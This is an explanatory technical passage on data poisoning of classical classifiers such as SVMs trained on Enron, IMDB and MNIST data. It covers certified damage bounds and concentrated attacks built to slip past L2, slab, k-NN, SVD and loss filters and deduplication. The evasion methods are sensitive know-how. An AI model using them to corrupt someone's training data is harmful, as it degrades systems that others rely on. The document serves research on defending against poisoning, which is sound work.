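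Distance filters are less reliable here. Paudice and colleagues tested label flips against the detector that had done well against the gradient attack, which measures the distance to the nearest of 20 randomly drawn trusted points. On the digits, it also worked against flips chosen for their high loss. On Spambase, it helped only a little against those flips, and random flips did more damage through the filter than the gradient attack did:

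| Data and attack, 20% poisoned | Clean error | No filter | With filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spambase, gradient attack | 11.2% | 19.5% | 11.6% |
| Spambase, random label flips | 11.2% | 18.0% | 14.9% |
| Digits 1 and 7, gradient attack | 3.7% | 39.1% | 7.0% |

Emails with flipped labels still have the features of real emails, so on average they lie closer to the genuine emails in their assigned class. The filter therefore removed nearly all of the damage from the gradient attack but less than half of the damage from random flips, where it cut the increase in error from 6.8 to 3.7 percentage points.

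### Attacks that had not tried to hide

Both 2018 studies concluded that an attacker has to choose between strength and concealment. To change a model greatly with a few points, the attacker has to place them far from the rest of the data, where a filter will find them. In the one-parameter example, if a filter discards every point beyond x = 3, a single point labelled −1 cannot lower θ below 0.89. Koh and colleagues found the same pattern with their five filters, which stopped all the earlier attacks they tested.

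However, the attackers in these tests had mostly not tried to pass a filter. Their optimisation only required each feature to stay within a permitted range, so the points moved to the edge of that range. Mei and Zhu's effort term was a partial exception. They included it partly because an attacker might prefer small changes "to evade detection", but they did not test it against a detector. The filters' success therefore shows that the most harmful points are conspicuous when the attacker ignores detection, but not how much harm an attacker could do with points chosen to look normal.

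Frederickson and colleagues began to measure this. They added a penalty to the attacker's objective that rules out any position more than a set distance from the nearest clean point. With the penalty, the poisoned points in most cases no longer had the highest outlier scores on the three real data sets. To measure the remaining damage, they used artificial data with two features, 50 clean points and one poisoned point. Without a filter, the poisoned point reduced accuracy from 96.1% to 87.8%. When the defender discarded points too far from their nearest neighbour, and the attacker stayed just within the limit, accuracy fell only to about 94%.

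The filter thus prevented about three quarters of the damage, but a poisoned point that passed it still did two percentage points of damage. The test used one poisoned point and one simple filter. Frederickson and colleagues also tried a penalty based on the distance to the k-th nearest neighbour, but that neighbour changes abruptly as the poisoned point moves, and the search often got stuck. They left that penalty out of their experiments and did not try to pass several filters at once.

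## 2017: a bound on the damage any attack can do past two filters

Frederickson and colleagues measured how much damage one kind of attack could do past one filter. A defender would rather know the most damage that any attack could do. Testing attacks can't establish this, because an untried attack might do more. The year before, Steinhardt and colleagues had found a way to compute an approximate upper limit on the damage, which they call a certificate, for a defender who uses the L2 and slab filters together. The same computation produces an actual attack, and comparing its damage with the limit shows how much more a better attack could do.

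### Replacing the test loss

In the bilevel problem, the attacker tries to maximise the test loss while the learner minimises the training loss. Steinhardt and colleagues replace this with an easier problem in which both work on the same function.

Let L_c(θ) be a model's average loss on the clean data and L_p(θ) its average loss on the poisoned points. If the training set is large and the weights are small, the trained model does about as well on new data as on the clean training data:

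L_test(θ̂) ≈ L_c(θ̂)

A loss is never negative, so adding the loss on the poisoned points cannot lower the total:

L_c(θ̂) ≤ L_c(θ̂) + ε L_p(θ̂)

The right-hand side is the total loss on all the training data, divided by the number of clean points. Training picks the θ̂ that makes this as small as possible. (Here a limit ρ on the length of θ takes the place of the usual penalty on large weights.) The most that an attacker can achieve with poisoned points from the feasible set F is therefore approximately bounded by

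M = max over D_p in F of min over θ of [L_c(θ) + ε L_p(θ)]

The attacker now tries to raise the combined loss, and the defender tries to lower it.

### Swapping the order

In M, the attacker moves first by choosing the poisoned points, and the defender then trains the best model for them. Suppose instead that the defender had to commit to a model first, and the attacker could choose the points after seeing it. This can only help the attacker, so the result is at least as large as M:

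M ≤ min over θ of max over D_p in F of [L_c(θ) + ε L_p(θ)]

The swap makes the attacker's part much simpler. Once the model is fixed, the poisoned points no longer affect each other through training, and each one should simply have the highest possible loss. The attacker can therefore place them all at the single feasible point that the model fits worst. This gives

U(θ) = L_c(θ) + ε · max over (x, y) in F of ℓ(θ; x, y)

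and M is at most U(θ) for every θ. A defender who stops the search early still has a valid bound on M, only a higher one than necessary.

For a convex loss such as the hinge loss, U is also convex, because the maximum of convex functions is convex. A search for its minimum therefore cannot get stuck at a point that is only locally lowest. U is convex whatever the shape of the feasible set, even if the set contains only whole-number word counts. Convexity also means that swapping the order of the minimisation and maximisation gives the same value, provided that the attacker can divide the poison between several points in any proportion. This equality is called minimax duality.

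For example, suppose the clean data are the same as in the earlier one-parameter model, with 50 points at x = 1 labelled +1 and 50 at x = −1 labelled −1, but the classifier is now sign(θx), trained with the hinge loss. The attacker adds 30 points, so ε is 0.3. A loose L2 filter keeps every point within 5 of its class average, so positive points can lie anywhere from −4 to 6.

For θ between 0 and 1, each clean point has a loss of 1 − θ. The worst feasible point is x = −4 with the label +1, which has a loss of 1 + 4θ. (By symmetry, x = 4 with the label −1 is just as bad, but the example always uses positive points.) So

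U(θ) = (1 − θ) + 0.3(1 + 4θ) = 1.3 + 0.2θ

For negative θ, the worst positive point is x = 6, and U rises steeply as θ falls. For θ above 1, U is at least 1.5. The minimum of U is therefore 1.3, at θ = 0, so no set of 30 poisoned points that passes the filter can raise the combined loss after training above 1.3.

If the attacker puts all 30 points at −4, the best model has θ = −0.25 and a combined loss of 1.25, slightly below the bound. With 28 points at −4 and two at 6, the combined loss is exactly 1.3, so here the bound is as low as it can be.

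### One search for both the bound and the attack

To find the lowest value of U, the defender can start from any model and repeatedly move downhill. Each step of this basic min-max algorithm does four things:

1. Find the feasible point (x_t, y_t) with the highest loss under the current model θ_{t−1}.
2. Compute U(θ_{t−1}) = L_c(θ_{t−1}) + ε ℓ(θ_{t−1}; x_t, y_t), and keep the lowest value found so far as the certificate U*.
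3. Update the model: θ_t = θ_{t−1} − η[∇L_c(θ_{t−1}) + ε ∇ℓ(θ_{t−1}; x_t, y_t)], where η is the step size.
4. Add (x_t, y_t) to the attack.

After εn steps, the attack has all its points. The hinge loss has no single slope at its corner, so the update there uses a subgradient, which is any value between the slopes on either side. Steinhardt and colleagues use a more elaborate update that also keeps the weights within the limit ρ. Koh and colleagues later published a version that adds a regularisation term to the simple update above and runs for a while before it starts to keep points.

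In the example, suppose the current model has θ = 0.1 and the step size is 0.1. The point at −4 has a margin of −0.4 and a loss of 1.4, while the clean loss is 0.9, so U = 0.9 + 0.3 × 1.4 = 1.32. The clean loss has slope −1 and the poisoned point's loss has slope 4, so U has slope −1 + 0.3 × 4 = 0.2. The algorithm adds the point to the attack and lowers θ by 0.02, to 0.08, where U is 1.316.

After a few more steps like this, θ falls below zero and the worst point becomes x = 6. The total slope is then −1 − 0.3 × 6 = −2.8, so adding this point raises θ by 0.28. It takes 14 steps of 0.02 to undo that. In the long run, the algorithm therefore adds 14 points at −4 for every point at 6, the same ratio as in the best attack (28 to 2).

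Finding the worst point is also manageable in real data. Since the hinge loss grows as the margin shrinks, the algorithm has to find the smallest margin y θ·x that the filters allow:

minimise y θ·x subject to ‖x − μ_y‖₂ ≤ r_y and |(μ₊ − μ₋)·(x − μ_y)| ≤ s_y

Here r_y and s_y are the thresholds of the L2 and slab filters for class y. This is a convex problem that standard software can solve. The algorithm solves it once for each label and takes the point with the higher loss.

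### Why the attack comes close to the bound

M is the highest combined loss that any attack can cause, so the algorithm's own attack can't cause a loss higher than M. A conference reviewer of the paper by Steinhardt and colleagues doubted this because the algorithm stops before reaching an exact solution, but accepted it after the authors replied. M therefore lies between the attack's combined loss and U*.

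The proof that these two values are close uses the idea of regret from online learning, where a learner has to choose a model before seeing the next example. Regret is the learner's total loss over all the steps minus the total loss of the best single model chosen in hindsight. In the algorithm, the loss at each step is U(θ_{t−1}), because the new point is always the worst one for the current model. The average over the steps is therefore at least U*. The best single model in hindsight is the one trained on the clean data and all the points in the attack, and its average loss is exactly the combined loss that the attack causes. So

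U* − combined loss of the attack ≤ regret / number of steps

With a well-chosen step size, the average regret of the update that Steinhardt and colleagues use shrinks at least as fast as one over the square root of the number of steps. A larger attack therefore tends to come closer to its bound.

### What the certificate assumes

The bound on M is proved, but inferring a real system's test error from M relies on several assumptions.

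One is that the test loss is close to the clean training loss. An attacker could try to break this with an overfitting attack, which leads the model to do well on the clean training data and badly on new data. Steinhardt and colleagues rule this out with a standard theorem from learning theory. If no example has a feature vector longer than R, then with probability 1 − δ the two losses differ by at most

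ρR [√(4/n) + √(log(1/δ) / 2n)]

for every model whose weights have length at most ρ. For 13,007 training examples and 95% confidence, this comes to about 0.028 × ρR. The product ρR is the largest margin that any allowed model can produce, so the theorem gives a tight guarantee only when regularisation keeps the margins small.

The derivation also assumes that the defender trains on all the clean data, although a real filter discards some of it. Steinhardt and colleagues report that training on the filtered data seemed to give similar results, but they could not prove a bound for that case. Koh and colleagues point out that this assumption favours the defender, because an attacker might place points so that the filter discards especially useful clean examples.

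The feasible set must also stay fixed, whatever the attacker adds. For the L2 and slab filters, this means using the true class averages, which no real defender knows. The algorithm also needs the clean data to compute L_c. Steinhardt and colleagues therefore recommend using the certificate to compare defences on known data sets before deploying the defences, and not as a guarantee for a system already in use.

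Finally, the loss has to be convex. With a neural network, an attacker might steer training into a poor local minimum, leaving the defender with a much higher loss than the bound allows. The algorithm might still find useful attacks on such models, but its upper bound would no longer hold.

Each result also applies only to the classifier for which the defender computed it. The same reviewer of Steinhardt and colleagues noted that a data set easy to attack with one model may be safer with another, and warned against treating a low bound as proof that a model is robust in general. Another reviewer thought the word "certificate" might mislead readers, since it has a stronger meaning in complexity theory.

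### Two image sets and two text sets

Steinhardt and colleagues first tested SVMs on two image datasets. MNIST-1-7 contains the handwritten 1s and 7s from MNIST, with 13,007 training images of 784 pixels each. Dogfish, which Koh and Liang had used, contains 1,800 images of dogs and fish, each described by 2,048 features from the Inception network. The defender applied both filters, using the true class averages. In the version the paper illustrates, the filters' thresholds exclude 30% of the clean data.

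On both data sets, the certificate stayed below 0.1 even when the attacker added 30% poisoned data. A misclassified example has a hinge loss of at least 1, so an average loss below 0.1 means the model misclassifies fewer than 10% of the clean training examples. The measured test error never exceeded 4% under any of the attacks, compared with about 1% on clean data.

The basic min-max attack nearly reached the bound and did more damage than two older methods. Adding clean points with flipped labels had little effect, and gradient attacks seemed to get stuck in local optima. Except at small poisoning fractions, the trained model fitted the min-max attack's points almost perfectly, so the combined loss came almost entirely from the clean data and the bound overstated the damage very little. The algorithm could choose a different point at every step, but most of its points ended up close to a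 single spot at the edge of the feasible set.

The two text collections, Enron and IMDB, were much easier to attack. They also required changes to the method, because the word counts in a poisoned email or review must be whole numbers. Steinhardt and colleagues ignored this requirement when computing the upper bound. The bound remains valid because giving the attacker a wider choice of points cannot lower the maximum. The attack itself needed whole-number counts, which made the search for the worst point a much harder integer problem. A commercial solver found approximate solutions for Enron, but IMDB was too large for it.

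For IMDB, they let the algorithm produce fractional counts, then rounded them at random. A count of 0.3 becomes 1 with 30% probability and 0 otherwise. Rounding tends to move a point further from its class average, so they tightened the distance limit beforehand to keep the rounded points inside the L2 filter. Koh and colleagues later noted that the tighter limit leaves the attacker with fewer options and weakens the attack.

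Even so, the attack raised the test error on IMDB from 12% to 23% with 3% poisoned data. This is the measured error of a model trained on the poisoned data, so it does not depend on the certificate's assumptions. The filters already used the true class averages, so better estimates of them would not have stopped the attack. Steinhardt and colleagues suggest that IMDB is vulnerable because it has many features with little relevance to the label, which give an attacker more room to place poisoned points without separating the classes any further.

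On both text sets, the upper bound was far above the loss that the attack caused. Some of this gap arises because the bound ignores the requirement that feature values be whole numbers, and some comes from the attack's approximate solver and rounding. The bounds therefore don't show how much more damage a better attack could do. On IMDB at least, later attacks by the same researchers did more damage with the same amount of poison.

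### When the poison moves the averages

If the defender computes the class averages from the mixture of clean and poisoned data, the attacker can no longer choose each poisoned point separately, because every point affects which others pass the filters. Steinhardt and colleagues therefore had to search over the whole set of poisoned points at once. They made this possible by treating the attack as a distribution that can place any share of the poison at any location.

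They then showed that four locations are enough, two in each class. In each class, the points at one location have a positive hinge loss and do direct damage, while those at the other have no loss and only shift the class average. If an attack has two points of the same kind in the same class, the attacker can move both to their midpoint. The class average stays the same, and so does the total loss, because the hinge loss is a straight line on each side of its corner. The midpoint also passes the filters if the two original points do, because the feasible set is convex for given averages.

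The filters and the loss depend only on the inner products (the sums of products of matching coordinates) between seven vectors: the four attack points, the two clean class averages and the model θ. The unknowns therefore fit in a 7 × 7 table of inner products, however many features the data has. Such a table describes real vectors only if it is positive semidefinite, meaning that no combination of the vectors has a negative squared length. Maximising a linear function under this condition is a semidefinite program, which standard software can solve. The attacker can then recover the points from the table.

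The shares of poison at the four locations are still unknown, so the algorithm tries many random combinations and keeps the one with the highest loss. This replaces the basic algorithm's search for a single worst point. The algorithm then draws εn points from the resulting distribution to form the attack. The feasible attacks no longer form a convex set, so duality does not hold and the attack's loss may not match the upper bound. The random search may also miss the worst combination, so the upper bound is itself approximate.

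The results were very different from those with the true averages:

| Data set | Class averages | Poisoning fraction | Clean error | Error after attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-1-7 | True | Up to 30% | 1% | At most 4% |
| Dogfish | True | Up to 30% | 1% | At most 4% |
| IMDB | True | 3% | 12% | 23% |
| MNIST-1-7 | From the mixture | 30% | 1% | 40% |
| Dogfish | From the mixture | 30% | 1% | 22% |

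The slab-rotating attack described earlier raised the average hinge loss on the MNIST-1-7 test set from 0.03 to 0.69, even with the L2 filter in place. A loss of 0.69 is more than ten times what an attack of the same size caused when the filters used the true averages.

But an attacker who supplies 30% as many points as the honest users has unusual control. With 5% or less, the highest combined loss on MNIST-1-7 was 0.12, and Steinhardt and colleagues consider the data set safe at that level. The results for Dogfish were similar. For these two image sets, estimating the averages on poisoned data is therefore dangerous mainly when the attack is large.

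### Why a loss filter can catch the basic attack

The basic algorithm searches for points that the current model fits badly, in order to raise the combined loss, L_c + ε L_p. If the trained model still fits the poisoned points badly, L_p alone can make the combined loss high, even though the model works well on clean data.

This happens in the one-parameter example when the attacker has only three points instead of 30, so that ε is 0.03. The poisoned points at −4 then contribute a slope of only 0.03 × 4 = 0.12, too little to outweigh the slope of −1 from the clean data. Training therefore ends at θ = 1, just as it could without any attack. The combined loss is 0.15, which equals the lowest value of U, so the algorithm has found the best possible attack by its own measure. But all of that loss comes from the poisoned points, and the model still classifies every clean point correctly with zero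 loss.

The three poisoned points are also easy to find. Each has a loss of 5, so a loss filter would rank them above every clean point. The basic algorithm's points only have to pass the L2 and slab filters, neither of which measures how well the trained model fits a point.

Koh and colleagues confirmed this weakness on the Enron emails with 3% poisoned data. They first improved how the basic attack handles whole-number word counts, but the loss filter still held the test error to 10.0%. Their own min-max attack avoids the problem by also requiring each poisoned point to have a low loss under decoy parameters chosen in advance.

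Extending the certificate to a loss filter is harder because that filter's feasible set depends on the trained model, which a successful attack changes a great deal. Koh and colleagues left open whether the method could provide a bound for this case.

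## 2018: why poisoned points placed together look normal

The basic min-max attack passed the L2 and slab filters, but a loss filter could catch it. In 2018, Koh and colleagues looked for poisoned points that would pass all five filters. Their first idea, which they call a concentrated attack, was to place the points in a few tight groups. Anomaly detectors flag examples that resemble nothing else in the training set, but an attacker who controls many examples can make them resemble each other.

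Statisticians call this effect masking. *Outlier Detection with Cluster Catch Digraphs* (2024) describes it as an outlier being hidden by similar ones nearby, and *Approximations to worst-case data dropping* (2024) traces discussion of it to a 1974 text on robust statistics by Hampel. To counter masking in regression, Atkinson proposed in 1986 fitting the model to subsamples to find groups of possible outliers before testing single points. But as far as Koh and colleagues knew, nobody had yet used masking deliberately to poison training data.

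### One email sent 124 times

Suppose an attacker writes an email of 25 different words, none of which appears in any honest email. As a list of word counts, the email has a squared length of 25. It is at right angles to every honest email because they share no words, so their inner product is zero. For simplicity, suppose every honest email also has a squared length of 25. With a poisoning fraction of 3%, the attacker can add 124 emails to the Enron data. These could be 124 different emails, each with its own 25 words, or 124 copies of the same one.

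If the poisoned emails are all different, each lies √50, or 7.07, from every other email in the training set. This is the highest possible k-NN score, because shared words only bring emails closer together. If the poisoned emails are copies, each has 123 neighbours at distance zero, so its score is zero. The defender always discards the highest-scoring 5% of each class, so the filter then removes unpoisoned emails instead. Six copies would have been enough, because the score depends only on the distance to the fifth-nearest neighbour. The attacker could have set up 20 such groups in different places.

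A defender could raise k. With k = 124, the 124th neighbour of each copy is an honest email, and the score returns to 7.07. However, the defender does not know how many points are poisoned. A large k also gives high scores to unusual kinds of honest email, such as 50 newsletters from the same company. *Classification Auto-Encoder based Detector against Diverse Data Poisoning Attacks* (2021), which proposes a different detector, lists among the limits of existing defences that nearest-neighbour methods fail when poisoned points are close together.

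The SVD filter ranks directions by their share of the data's total squared length and keeps the leading ones. The 124 copies all lie in one direction, whose share is 124/4,261, or 2.9%. At most 34 directions can have a share that large, so the filter keeps the copies' direction whenever it keeps at least 34, and every copy then scores zero. If the 124 emails were all different, the same 2.9% would be spread over 124 directions with 0.02% each. Thousands of other directions could rank higher, so the filter would be more likely to leave out the emails' directions. Any email whose direction it left out would be at a distance of 5, its full length, from the space spanned by the directions it kept.

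The loss filter also favours groups over single stray points, and the example shows how large a group the attacker needs. Honest emails contain none of the 25 words, so the only cost of giving those words weight is the penalty on large weights. With m copies in a training set of N emails, the trained model gives each copy a margin of

25m / (λN), up to a maximum of 1.

Koh and colleagues use λ = 0.09 for Enron, where N is 4,261, so λN is about 383. A single poisoned email has a margin of 0.07 and a loss of 0.93. With 16 copies of that email, the margin reaches 1 and the loss falls to zero. If the attacker instead sends 124 different emails, each still has a loss of 0.93, and adding more different emails doesn't lower it.

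The example is easy for the attacker because it uses words that never occur in honest mail, but such words cannot cause errors on honest mail. To do harm, a poisoned email has to use words that matter for classifying other emails, and the clean data then pushes the weights of those words in the opposite direction. Placing poisoned points together makes a low loss more likely but does not guarantee it, so two of the three attacks that Koh and colleagues developed also limit the loss directly.

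### Why class averages barely move

Placing points together does much less against the L2 and slab filters. Suppose the poisoned points make up 3% as many points as the clean ones in their class, and all lie at the same spot, at distance 10 from the clean average. The new average moves towards them by

10 × 0.03 / 1.03 = 0.29

so their L2 score falls only from 10 to 9.71. The k-NN score of the same points would fall to zero.

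The shift is larger if the attacker puts all the poison in one class. On Enron, 124 poisoned emails would move the spam average by 0.91 if they were all labelled as spam, or the legitimate-email average by 0.41 if they were all labelled as legitimate. Even a shift of 0.91 leaves the poisoned emails with a score of 9.09.

The slab filter also depends on the line joining the two averages. A small shift in the averages noticeably changes the line's direction only if they are close together. Koh and colleagues therefore describe these filters as stable when the attack is small and the clean data is well clustered.

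Under other conditions, clusters can defeat detectors that use averages too. *Should I Raise The Red Flag?* (2019), a survey of anomaly scoring, notes that a cluster of outliers can skew the estimated mean and covariance until no outlier is far enough from the mean to detect. Detectors that keep updating are especially exposed. *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* (2010) examines detectors that add each accepted point x to a working set of n points and remove an old point x₀, which changes the centre c to

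c + (x − x₀)/n

Every accepted point can move the centre a little, and the clean points that would limit this movement are gradually removed. Removing the oldest point or a random one does not make the detector secure. If the detector instead removes the point nearest to the new one, an attacker can still defeat it with a feasible amount of work. The L2 and slab filters avoid this problem because the defender fits them once, to a data set that still contains all the clean points.

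### Fixed or refitted constraints

For the L2 and slab filters, the attacker therefore writes the filters into the optimisation as constraints on where the poisoned points may lie. If β stands for the fitted numbers of a filter, such as the two class averages, the attacker's problem becomes

maximise L_test(θ̂) over the choice of D_p,

subject to D_p having εn points, all inside the feasible set F_β.

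As before, θ̂ is the result of training on D_c and D_p together. The difficulty is that F_β itself depends on D_p.

Koh and colleagues deal with this by alternating between fitting the filters and choosing the poisoned points. The attacker first fits the filters to the clean data and finds the most damaging points that pass them. The attacker then refits the filters to the clean and poisoned points together, finds new points that pass the refitted filters, and repeats this until the points stop changing. Each round makes progress as long as the current points still pass the filters after refitting.

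In the example with a distance of 10, the attacker gains little. If the L2 threshold stays at 10, the first round moves the average by 0.29, so the attacker can move the points out to 10.29. This moves the average slightly further, and the distance eventually settles at 10.30. With a poisoning fraction of 30%, it would settle at 13.0.

A simpler method is for the attacker to fit the filters to the clean data and never refit them. The defender fits the real filters to the clean and poisoned data together, so the attacker's constraints are inexact, but with 3% poisoning the error is small. Koh and colleagues found that refitting made their attacks only slightly stronger, and they used fixed constraints for most of their experiments.

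### Two locations are enough

The poisoned points have to stay together to pass the k-NN, SVD and loss filters, but the most damaging attack within the L2 and slab limits might need points spread over many places. If so, an attacker who kept them together would need more points to do the same harm.

Koh and colleagues proved that an attacker can match any poisoning attack on a binary SVM or logistic regression model using copies of only two points, one in each class. The result assumes that the defender discards everything outside a fixed feasible set before training, and that the feasible set for each class is convex, meaning that it contains the whole straight line between any two of its points. If some set of poisoned points leads the defender to learn the parameters θ̂, then copies of two points can produce exactly the same θ̂ without increasing the total number of poisoned points. The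 number of copies of each point may be a fraction.

The theorem also makes the attacker's search much smaller. For the Enron dataset, where each email has 5,116 features, the attacker would have to choose 634,384 numbers for 124 separate emails but only 10,232 for two.

### The proof for the hinge loss

Training stops where the slope of the objective is zero:

λθ̂ + (sum of the slopes of the clean losses) + (sum of the slopes of the poisoned losses) = 0

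The proof sums the losses instead of averaging them, so changing the number of poisoned points does not change the strength of the regularisation. Because the regularised objective is strictly convex, only one θ can satisfy this equation. The poisoned points enter the equation only through the sum of their slopes at θ̂, so any other set with the same sum leads to the same model.

With the hinge loss, a point with a margin above 1 has a slope of zero, and the attacker can drop it without changing anything. A point with a margin below 1 is active, and its slope is −yx. Take the m active poisoned points with the label +1, and let x̄ be their average. Their slopes add up to

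−(x₁ + x₂ + … + x_m) = −m x̄

which is also the sum for m copies of x̄, provided that x̄ is active too. It is, because its margin θ̂·x̄ is the average of the m original margins, all of which are below 1. The point x̄ also passes the filter, because a convex set contains the average of any of its points. The attacker can therefore replace all m points by m copies of x̄, and do the same with the points labelled −1.

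For example, suppose θ̂ = (0.5, 0.2) and the attacker has three positive points at (−2, 1), (0, 3) and (−1, −1). Their margins are −0.8, 0.6 and −0.7, so all three are active, and their slopes add up to (3, −3). The average of the three points is (−1, 1), which has a margin of −0.3. The slopes of three copies of this point also add up to (3, −3).

The number of copies of a point may not be whole when the point's margin is exactly 1. The hinge loss has a corner there, so its slope can be −yx multiplied by any number from 0 to 1, and the point counts as only part of a point in the average. An attacker with many points can round the number of copies with little effect.

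Steinhardt and colleagues used the same averaging step but needed four locations, because points with zero loss could still shift the class averages. These points have no effect once the feasible set is fixed.

### Logistic regression and more than two classes

Logistic regression uses the loss log(1 + exp(−y θ·x)), which has no flat part. Every point therefore has some slope, and the slope is steeper for points that the model fits badly. Because the slopes differ, the plain average of the original points no longer works. The attacker instead takes an average weighted by each point's slope. This weighted average lies in the same direction as the original sum of slopes and is still inside the convex feasible set.

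The new location does not need more copies than there were original points. Take two points in the same class with margins of −2 and 2. Their pulls are 0.88 and 0.12, totalling 1.00. Their average, weighted by pull, has a margin of −1.52, where a single copy has a pull of 0.82. The attacker therefore needs only about 1.2 copies to replace the two points. Koh and colleagues proved that the number of points needed never increases for the logistic loss, or for any other smooth, convex, increasing function of −y θ·x whose second derivative, divided by its first, never increases.

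The number of locations grows with the number of classes. A multi-class SVM gives each class its own weights, and its loss compares the score of a point's labelled class with the highest score among the other classes. The slope therefore depends on the label and on which other class scores highest. The attacker can average all the points that share both, because the same other class also scores highest at their average. Each of the k labels has k − 1 possible other classes, so k(k − 1) locations are enough, which is 2 for two classes and 90 for the ten digits of MNIST.

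### Filters that change when the points move together

The L2, slab, loss and SVD filters all have convex feasible sets once the defender has fitted them. The k-NN filter's feasible set is not convex, because it consists of separate regions around existing points, but a large group of copies still passes the filter. The theorem assumes that the feasible set stays the same whatever the attacker does. Replacing a spread-out attack with copies can change the feasible set, because the defender fits the filters to data that includes the copies.

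The change can be zero for the L2 and slab filters. If all the poisoned points in a class are active under the hinge loss, the copies have the same average as the originals, so the class average stays the same. Koh and colleagues argue informally that the change tends to help the attacker with the other three filters, because the copies make one another look more normal. They say only that the new attack is likely to pass if the old one did. The theorem shows that two good locations exist, but the attacker still has to find them.

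### Whole-number word counts

Emails pose a further difficulty because their word counts must be whole numbers, and a set of whole-number points is not convex. Averaging three emails, for example, can give a word a count of one third. As in the earlier attack on IMDB, Koh and colleagues first allow fractional counts and then round them at random, which leaves the average counts unchanged.

Rounding undoes some of the concentration. Suppose the planned email has 100 words with a count of 0.3 each. Two copies that were identical before rounding now have a 42% chance of differing on any one of these words, so on average they differ on 42 words and lie about 6.5 apart.

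Rounding also makes the emails longer than planned. The planned email has a squared length of 100 × 0.3² = 9. After rounding, each word has a 30% chance of having a count of 1, so the squared length averages 30. The typical length therefore rises from 3 to about 5.5. If the class average contains none of these words and the L2 threshold is 4, the planned email would pass, but nearly all of its rounded versions would fail.

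One solution is to plan with a lower threshold, as Steinhardt and colleagues did. Here the attacker would have to reduce each count to 0.16, giving the planned email a length of only 1.6, so that the expected squared length after rounding is 16, the square of the filter's threshold. But a planning threshold of 1.6 would also rule out an email with 16 whole words, which has a length of exactly 4 and doesn't change when rounded.

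Koh and colleagues instead put the expected squared distance after rounding directly into the constraint. For a planned email x, a rounded version x̂ and a class average μ, it is

E‖x̂ − μ‖² = f(x₁) + f(x₂) + … + f(x_d) − 2x·μ + ‖μ‖²

where d is the number of words in the vocabulary and f(x_i) is the expected square of the i-th count after rounding. At whole numbers, f is simply the square, and between them it follows a straight line. For a count of 2.3, for example, it is 5.5, compared with 5.29 for the ordinary square. The formula for f is

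f(x) = the largest value of (2j + 1)x − j(j + 1) over j = 0, 1, 2, …

Each value of j gives a straight line, and f equals the highest of these lines at every point. The attacker can therefore replace f(x_i) with an extra variable that must lie on or above all the lines. This turns the L2 limit into a set of linear constraints, which a linear program can handle efficiently. For each word, Koh and colleagues include only enough lines to reach the highest count of that word in the data set.

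In the example, the new constraint allows either 100 words at 0.16 or 16 whole words, but not 100 words at 0.3, so the attacker no longer gains by spreading small fractions over many words. In practice, the planned counts come out close to whole numbers, so rounding changes them less. This matters because the constraint limits only the average distance. If an email at the limit had many fractional counts, a large share of its rounded versions would still be too far out.

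Koh and colleagues also repeat the rounded emails to bring them closer together. Instead of rounding 124 times, the attacker rounds 62 times and includes each result twice, or 41 times and includes each result three times. They found that two or three copies worked well. So few copies do not give an email five neighbours at distance zero, so passing the k-NN filter still depends on different roundings being fairly close to each other. More copies would help, but they would leave room for fewer independent roundings, whose average would tend to be further from the planned email.

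Some rounded points still fail to get past the filters. Rounding occasionally turns a planned word count of 0.01 into 1, and if the model gives that word a large weight, the email can have a high loss and the loss filter may remove it.

### Deleting the duplicates

A defender could first delete repeated examples, which would reduce an attack with two locations to two points. Koh and colleagues reply that the attacker can add a little random noise to each copy, making the copies different but keeping them close together. For word counts, rounding already does this, although the attacker would have to give up the exact repeats.

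Adding noise to poisoned points works well against a defender who deletes only exact copies, but many defenders also remove near-copies. *Privacy Side Channels in Machine Learning Systems* (2023) describes a standard method, in which a neural network turns each example into a list of numbers and the defender removes examples whose lists point in almost the same direction. The attacker then needs enough noise to avoid this deletion, but not so much that the k-NN filter removes the points. The range of suitable noise may be wide, because the k-NN filter discards only the most isolated 5% of each class. Poisoned points can therefore be about as far apart as ordinary emails, and a defender who deleted everything closer together than that would lose a lot of clean data.

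An attacker can also exploit deduplication. If the defender deletes every copy of a repeated example, the attacker can get an honest email deleted by submitting a copy of it. *Privacy Side Channels in Machine Learning Systems* uses this effect to find out whether a particular example is in the training set.

Closeness may help a defender who has already found some of the poison. *SAGE* (October 2026) starts from a small set of training examples that someone has inspected and marked as clean or poisoned, then uses their similarity to the remaining examples to find more poison. In the Enron attack, a random sample of 100 emails would contain about three poisoned ones. A person might well recognise them, since Koh and colleagues designed their points to pass automatic filters and accept that the word counts might not correspond to any grammatical sentence. *SAGE* relies on poisoned examples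 lying in related regions, as they do in a concentrated attack. An attacker could spread the points out, though this might make the attack less damaging or easier to detect. *SAGE* leaves tests of such attacks to future work.

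## 2018: three ways to compute an attack built to pass all five filters

Koh and colleagues developed three algorithms for choosing where to place the poisoned points. All three concentrate the points and constrain them to pass the L2 and slab filters. They differ mainly in how they avoid solving the full bilevel problem. The influence attack follows the gradient of the test loss. In the KKT attack, the attacker first chooses a bad model and then solves for the points that produce it. The improved min-max attack uses the same kind of bad model to fix the basic min-max attack's weakness against the loss filter.

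### The influence attack

The attacker's problem is to

maximise L_test(θ̂) over x₊ and x₋, with (x₊, +1) and (x₋, −1) both in F.

Here F contains the valid inputs that pass both the L2 and slab filters. A label has only two values, so the attacker cannot adjust it by following a gradient and has to decide beforehand how many copies of each point to use. Koh and colleagues give each class a share of the poison equal to the other class's share of the clean data. About 30% of the Enron emails are spam, so about 87 of the 124 poisoned emails are labelled spam and 37 are labelled legitimate. Flipping the labels of randomly chosen emails would give the same split on average.

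The attack, which is a form of projected gradient ascent, then repeats four steps:

1. Train the SVM on the clean data and all the copies of the two points.
2. Compute the gradient of the test loss with respect to the features of each point, by the implicit differentiation described earlier.
3. Move each point a short distance along its gradient.
4. If a point has left F, replace it with the nearest point in F.

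The last step is called projection. Suppose the class average is (2, 1), the L2 threshold is 5, and step 3 has moved a point to (−4, 9). The point differs from the average by (−6, 8), a distance of 10, so projection halves this difference and puts the point at (−1, 5). There is no formula this simple when the slab filter is added, but the feasible set is still convex, so a standard solver can find the nearest point.

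The hinge loss causes trouble in step 2. Away from its corner, its second derivative is zero, so the Hessian contains only the regularisation term, and the formula ignores the resistance of the training points that hold the boundary in place. A poisoned point with a margin above 1 has no gradient at all and never moves. Koh and colleagues therefore compute the gradient with a smoothed loss,

ℓ_smooth(θ; x, y) = δ log(1 + exp((1 − y θ·x)/δ))

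where δ is a small positive number. With δ = 0.1, the smoothed and ordinary losses are both about 0.50 at a margin of 0.5, and at a margin of 1 they are 0.07 and 0. The smoothed loss has a second derivative of 2.5 at that margin, so training points near the corner now count in the Hessian. The attacker still uses the ordinary hinge loss in step 1, because the defender does.

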